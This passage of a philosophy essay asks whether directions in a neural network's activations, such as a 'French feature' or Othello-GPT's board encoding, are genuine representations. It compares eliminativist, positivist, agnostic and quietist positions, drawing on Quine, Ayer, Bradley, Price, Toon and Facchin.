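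By this method, "the French feature of layer 12 does not exist" becomes "either nothing in layer 12 is a feature that represents French text, or two or more things are". The second half causes trouble here. If several directions close to v all represent French, the whole statement is true, although a realist would be delighted. An eliminativist should therefore avoid "the" and say something general:

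For every x, if x is a state of this network, then x does not represent anything.

The variable ranges over the network's states, and the speaker denies that any of them represents, without having to refer to a representation. Because of cases like the dragon direction, it is safer to read "does not represent anything" as a single predicate meaning "is not a representation".

Quine's approach also lets an eliminativist describe the disagreement by saying that realists accept the sentence "layer 12 has a feature that represents French text" and eliminativists reject it. This requires sentences to exist, but not French features. Describing the dispute this way doesn't make it a dispute about words. As Quine points out, we can likewise describe seeing Naples as having a name that forms a true sentence when put before "sees Naples", but there is nothing linguistic about seeing Naples.

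### What the denial commits its speaker to

Eliminativists can deny that a network has any representations without committing themselves to representations. Their denial requires only that the network exist, and it would be true even if the network had no states. It is still an ontological claim, because a single state that represented something would make it false. Similarly, "There is no dentist in the village" commits us to a village but not to a dentist, and one dentist in the village would make it false.

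Philosophers today generally classify denials that something exists as metaphysical claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysics* (2007) says that first causes and unchanging things were once the subject matter of metaphysics, but that denying the existence of either would now count as a metaphysical assertion.

Denials can carry more commitments under a rival approach to ontological commitment, which asks what in the world makes a statement true. It isn't obvious what could make it true that something is absent. Russell thought that such truths needed special negative facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory*, he claimed that this suggestion nearly caused a riot at a Harvard seminar. Rettler thinks that every true sentence has something that makes it true, but notes that others may make an exception for sentences that say something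 doesn't exist. If Rettler is right and only negative facts can make such sentences true, eliminativists who deny that there are representations are committed to negative facts, which are also controversial.

Eliminativists can avoid this result by following Schaffer (2008). *Truthmaker commitments* argues that none of the leading accounts of truth-making gives a workable measure of ontological commitment. In Schaffer's view, truth-making instead helps to settle what is fundamental, so it complements Quine's test without replacing it. An eliminativist could then hold that the network's physical states are fundamental, and that their nature explains why none of them represents anything.

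Eliminativists' further commitments come from their other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that commitments belong first to theories, and to people only through the theories they accept. An eliminativist who accepts the results of a probe is committed to activations. One who accepts the results of an intervention is also committed to changes in these activations having effects, and one who states either result using v is committed to vectors, unless some paraphrase removes them. Denying representations removes one kind of thing from an eliminativist's ontology but leaves everything that the probes and interventions require.

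### Four attitudes that look like denial

Not everybody who refuses to say that layer 12 represents French is an eliminativist. At least three other attitudes can lead to the same refusal:

| Who | What they do | Do they make an ontological claim about representations? |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | Asserts that there are none | Yes |
| Positivist | Calls the question of whether there *really* are any meaningless | No, the claim is about language |
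| Agnostic | Suspends judgement | No |
| Abstainer | Describes the network without using the word | No, unless they add that the description leaves nothing out |

All four can accept that French texts score high along v and that raising the score makes French output more likely, and so believe in activations and causes. They may treat vectors differently. A positivist who follows Carnap will say that there are vectors, but regard this as a consequence of adopting a convenient language. An agnostic may be as unsure about vectors as about representations. An abstainer is committed to whatever the replacement description needs. This will usually include vectors, because the obvious way to avoid "represents" is to talk about v.

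Fictionalists who call representation talk useful but untrue are eliminativists about what the talk literally says, while constructive empiricists are agnostics. Egan is harder to place because she accepts representations but denies that a special relation joins them to their contents. That denial is also an ontological claim, so deflationists can't claim to be neutral about what exists merely because what they reject is a relation.

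### Why a positivist can't be an eliminativist

The positivist's argument that talk of content is empty metaphysics is inconsistent with the eliminativist's conclusion that there are no contents. Ayer makes the parallel point about religion in *Language, Truth, and Logic*. He argues that "there is a god" is nonsense if it refers to a being beyond all possible experience, but that this gives atheists no support, because the negation of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless. The argument also counts against agnostics, who think one of the two sentences is true and only doubt that we can tell which.

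If "layer 12 really represents French" is meant in a sense that no test could detect, a positivist who dismisses it must also dismiss "layer 12 doesn't really represent French" for the same reason.

Ayer allows one exception. If somebody counts thunder as both necessary and sufficient for the truth of "Jehovah is angry", then for this person the sentence just means that it is thundering, so both the sentence and its denial are meaningful. Similarly, suppose a team uses "layer 12 represents French" to mean only that some direction sorts texts with 90% accuracy and has the right effects on the output. A positivist can then deny that layer 12 represents French, but the denial is an ordinary empirical claim, and it is false if there is a direction as good as v.

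Ayer expects religious believers to refuse to translate claims about God into claims about regularities in nature, because they think God is more than a regularity. Realists about content are more divided. Those who define content by information and use may accept a similar translation of claims about content, provided it is complicated enough. A positivist can call a realist's claim meaningless only if the realist refuses every such translation, but then the positivist can't contradict the claim either, because the denial of a meaningless claim is also meaningless.

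### Bradley's retort

F. H. Bradley, a British idealist whom Ayer often targeted, had anticipated this sort of attack. In *Appearance and Reality* (1893), he says that anyone ready to prove metaphysical knowledge impossible is "a brother metaphysician with a rival theory of first principles". He argues that to say reality is such that our knowledge can't reach it is to claim to know something about reality. And if we had no idea of anything beyond appearances, we couldn't say that our knowledge fails to go beyond them.

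This is a good argument against one kind of agnostic. Someone who says "layer 12 may have a content, but no experiment could ever reveal it" is claiming that contents make no detectable difference to anything, and we can fairly ask how they know that. An agnostic who says only that experiments so far have not settled the matter makes no such claim, so the objection does not apply.

Ayer thought he escaped Bradley's objection too. In *The Elimination of Metaphysics* he concedes that it may have some force against Immanuel Kant, who held that the human mind falls into contradictions when it tries to go beyond possible experience. Kant's claim is about what our minds happen to be like, and a critic can ask how he found the limit of possible experience without going beyond it. Ayer instead states a rule for when sentences have a literal meaning and points out which sentences break it, without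 claiming that there is a region we can't enter.

In *Metaphysical Meaning*, McGinn objects that positivists such as Ayer can't explain how they identify a sentence as metaphysical if it has no meaning. Noticing that it is gibberish isn't enough, because most gibberish isn't metaphysics. McGinn concludes that positivists recognise metaphysical sentences by understanding them, and that this refutes their position. But a positivist can instead classify a sentence by how the speaker answers questions about it. If somebody says that layer 12 really represents French, we can ask which results would count for or against this. If the speaker rejects every suggestion and also denies that the sentence is true by definition, the positivist has grounds to classify it as metaphysical without having understood it.

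A more serious difficulty is that a sentence's failing Ayer's test does not show that realists have nothing to be right about. If the test is only a definition, realists can ignore it. Ayer needs the further premise that, for every fact, some possible observation bears on it. That premise is about facts, not words, so it is much like the rival theory that Bradley described. D'Oro, in *Why the attempt to bury metaphysics failed*, similarly argues that logical positivism ends up with a metaphysics of its own.

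Ayer's reply therefore succeeds only while he keeps to language. A positivist may ask realists what they mean, and may stop listening if no answer comes, without making any claim about what exists. (Ayer himself grew less attached to the book. The New World's *Everyday philosophy the world according to AJ Ayer* recalls that when Bryan Magee asked him in 1976 about its main defects, he laughed and said that "nearly all of it was false".)

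### Avoiding the question instead of answering it

Huw Price, who wants philosophers to study what words do before asking what they stand for, faces the same charge, though he doesn't rely on a test of meaning. Legg and Giladi (2018), in *Metaphysics - Low in Price, High in Value*, ask whether he is simply denying that our words refer to things, which would be a metaphysical claim. They report his answer that he avoids metaphysical claims rather than denying them. A nominalist says that there are literally no universals, such as redness. Price calls himself a *quietist*, meaning that he won't say whether there are any.

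His best illustration comes from biology. Evolutionary biologists don't think God created the species, but they don't need the word "God" to say so. They explain where species came from without it. Researchers could treat representation the same way, by describing only what raises the score along v and what later layers do with it.

Legg and Giladi argue that Price can't sustain his quietism. Price distinguishes *e-representation*, in which one thing varies with another, as a fuel gauge's needle varies with the fuel in the tank, from *i-representation*, which consists in a state's role in a system of inferences. He matches these with two kinds of "world", the natural environment and the totality of facts. Legg and Giladi call this a dualism of words and world, and object that Price never explains how its two sides fit together when people communicate. They also argue that, if quietism fails,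 the only motivation left for his project is a nominalist's preference for a sparse world.

Part of this charge is true by definition, because Legg and Giladi count any sufficiently general inquiry into the nature and structure of reality as metaphysics. On that definition, much of physics is metaphysics too. Price can also say that distinguishing two uses of "represents" is no more a theory of reality than distinguishing two uses of "bank". Legg and Giladi have a stronger case when they quote his description of naturalism, which he wants to honour, as partly the ontological doctrine that "all there is is the world studied by science". That doctrine is a claim about what exists. Price could retreat to his more modest recommendation, that philosophy should begin with what we know from science about human beings, but then he can't use the stronger doctrine to exclude anything.

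A biologist's account of evolution that never mentions God is compatible with God's existence, and even with God's having played some part in the process. To conclude that God did not create the species, we have to add that the account is complete, or at least that it leaves no role for God. Similarly, someone who explains how layer 12 works without mentioning representations is not denying that they exist, but if they add that there is nothing more to the layer's representing French, they are making a claim about what exists.

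### Does the denial use what it denies?

Critics also object that eliminativists refute themselves by stating their view. They argue that the sentence "Nothing represents anything" represents the world as being a certain way, so it is itself a representation and therefore false. Similarly, they say that nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it.

In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon discusses the problem for human minds. Toon thinks the philosopher Paul Churchland has a good reply for people who deny that there are beliefs. Their critic assumes that asserting something requires a belief, which Churchland disputes. Churchland expects neuroscience to explain assertion in some other way.

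Toon's own view is at greater risk of undermining itself. Toon thinks that inner representations are a useful fiction. When we say that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, we pretend that he carries a notebook inside him with the time written in it. We are really asserting facts about his behaviour, such as that he hurries to the platform at 12.02. But a fiction is itself a representation, and treating something as a fiction seems to require imagination, which is a mental state, so the theory appears to need what it calls fictional.

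Toon answers by separating public representations from inner ones. Sentences, maps and notebooks exist and have content, which they get from the rules of the social practices in which people use them. Pretence is also a public practice, and doesn't depend on what anybody imagines. An actor who plays the detective in *An Inspector Calls* while thinking about picking up the children from school is still pretending to be the detective. So the theory can be stated with public representations alone. Toon admits that it doesn't explain how sentences get their meaning, and only sketches a possible explanation, but says this makes the theory incomplete rather than incoherent.

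Toon also justifies treating the two kinds so differently by arguing that our ordinary concept of representation applies to things that represent by social convention, and that nothing inside a head is subject to social conventions. Toon concludes that the idea of an inner representation is incoherent as well as false, and compares it to the nineteenth-century idea of an atom as a point that has no size but carries forces, which physicists found useful although it made little sense. The argument depends heavily on the word "ordinary". Toon allows that somebody might develop a coherent technical notion of representation, but thinks nobody has done so yet. Harding's three criteria don't mention conventions, so using them avoids this particular incoherence, though they may have other problems.

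The objection has much less force against people who deny only that networks have representations. They can assert "No state of this network represents anything" and still have beliefs and intentions of their own, because those are not states of the network. Even if a language model printed the sentence, someone who agreed with Toon could say that the printed words have a public meaning although the activations that produced them have none.

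But someone who denies representations only in networks needs a reason that doesn't also apply to brains. Suppose an eliminativist argues that layer 12 doesn't represent French because a complete account of it mentions only causes and effects. The same might be true of a complete physical account of a brain. If the argument works for networks, it seems to work for brains, and the eliminativist then needs Toon's answer or Churchland's after all. Toon's argument from convention also applies to both. Searle's view that only biological systems really represent anything does exclude networks without excluding brains, but he would have to show why biology matters.

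### Who has to prove what

Eliminativists claim that there are no representations, so they need evidence, just as realists do. If nobody has told us of a dentist in the village, we can reasonably withhold belief in one. But to assert that there is no dentist, we need more evidence, such as from knocking on every door. Agnostics and abstainers need no such evidence.

The most careful attempt to knock on the doors concerns brains. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, answers philosophers such as Thomson and Piccinini, who say that neuroscientists have observed representations. The target is *structural representations*, which work like maps. Facchin notes that a representation is a relation between a vehicle and what it represents, so looking into a brain could at best reveal the vehicle. A suitable vehicle must meet four conditions:

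1. It has the same structure as its target. Parts of the vehicle match parts of the target one to one, and one relation among the vehicle's parts mirrors one relation among the target's. On a map of France, the dot for Paris is above the dot for Lyon, and Paris is north of Lyon.
2. This similarity guides action, so that a better match makes success more likely.
3. It can do so when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as when we plan a trip at home.
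4. The system can detect errors in it.

Facchin then goes through the candidates. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts to match with parts of anything. The brain's maps of the body seem to have the right structure, since neighbouring areas of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the body, but Facchin doubts that this layout guides action. In a 2016 study, Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. The wiring order followed the map in some rats but not in others. All the rats learned to tell infrared lights apart with a high success rate.

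The rats with the orderly wiring learned faster, which a defender of maps could fairly count as a kind of success. Facchin replies with evidence that more sites in the motor cortex represent more than one limb as it develops after birth. Movement improves while the match between sites and limbs becomes less exact. Many neurons also respond to several things at once. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to smells and the timing of events as well as to places, so they don't match places one to one.

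The last main candidate is the set of all the responses a brain area can produce. Similar stimuli often produce similar responses, so the set as a whole mirrors the set of stimuli. But an area can't produce all its responses at once, and Facchin argues that things that never exist together can't be parts of one vehicle.

Facchin presents these as arguments from principle that such candidates *can't* meet the conditions, not as a generalisation from a few failures. If they succeed, better recordings of the same candidates would make no difference. Facchin does allow that new techniques might reveal kinds of vehicle not yet identified. If critics say that studying responses is the wrong way to look for maps, Facchin tells them to find a better one, since their own side relied on this method when it announced that it had observed them. That demand is fair as long as the conclusion is that nobody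 has observed structural representations. Concluding that there are none would also require a reason to think the list of candidates is complete.

An eliminativist about networks would also have to say what would count as a representation, list the states that might qualify, and show that each fails in a way that a real representation wouldn't. Some of this is easier than with brains, because researchers can record every activation. But listing the candidates is harder than it sounds because, given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, eliminativists and realists both have to say which ways of dividing up the activations count.

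Othello-GPT would be a good test case. Its values for the squares all exist at the same time, as Facchin requires of a vehicle's parts, and the editing experiments give some evidence that the match between directions and squares guides action. To show that this match amounts to a map, researchers would also need to find a relation among the directions that mirrors a relation among the squares, such as being next to each other, and show that the network's moves depend on it. If a thorough search found no such relation, that would be good evidence that the network has no structural representation of the board in those directions.

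The French feature would fail Facchin's conditions. Its score is a single number, with no parts that could match the parts of anything else, so at most it *indicates* French, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. Facchin thinks it is far from clear that indicators are representations in any robust sense, because they may be only links in a causal chain. A realist who uses Harding's criteria could accept the same measurements of v as Facchin and still call v a representation. An eliminativist who denies the example sentence on these grounds would have to argue that Harding's standard is too low, and searching layer 12 further would not settle that.
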